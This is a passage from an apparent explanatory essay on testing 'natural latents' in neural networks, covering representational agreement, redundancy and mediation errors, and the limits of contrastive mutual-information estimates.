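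Agreement also doesn't show that one division into variables is better than another. Both linear networks receive the same kind of input and learn the same rule. If they learned two unrelated rules from the same inputs, their representations would have almost nothing in common. Larger networks often share pixels or tokens, and may share much of their training data. They may therefore agree because their data already divide the world in the same way, which was also the doubt about satellite images and medical scans. The rendered images come closer to testing a different division, and the content learned from them changed with the views.

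None of these experiments measured both errors for one latent over the same observables, which would directly test whether it is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell measured both errors for their resampled latent, but on 24 simulated measurements rather than in a trained network. To run the test on a language model, a researcher could use two passages from a document as the observables and a feature of the model as the latent.

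Mediation would be much harder to check than redundancy, because failing to find remaining dependence doesn't show that there is none. The standard contrastive estimate gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and with 1,024 candidates that bound can't exceed 10 bits. A low estimate could therefore mean either that the feature explains nearly everything the passages share or that the estimator failed to detect the remaining dependence.
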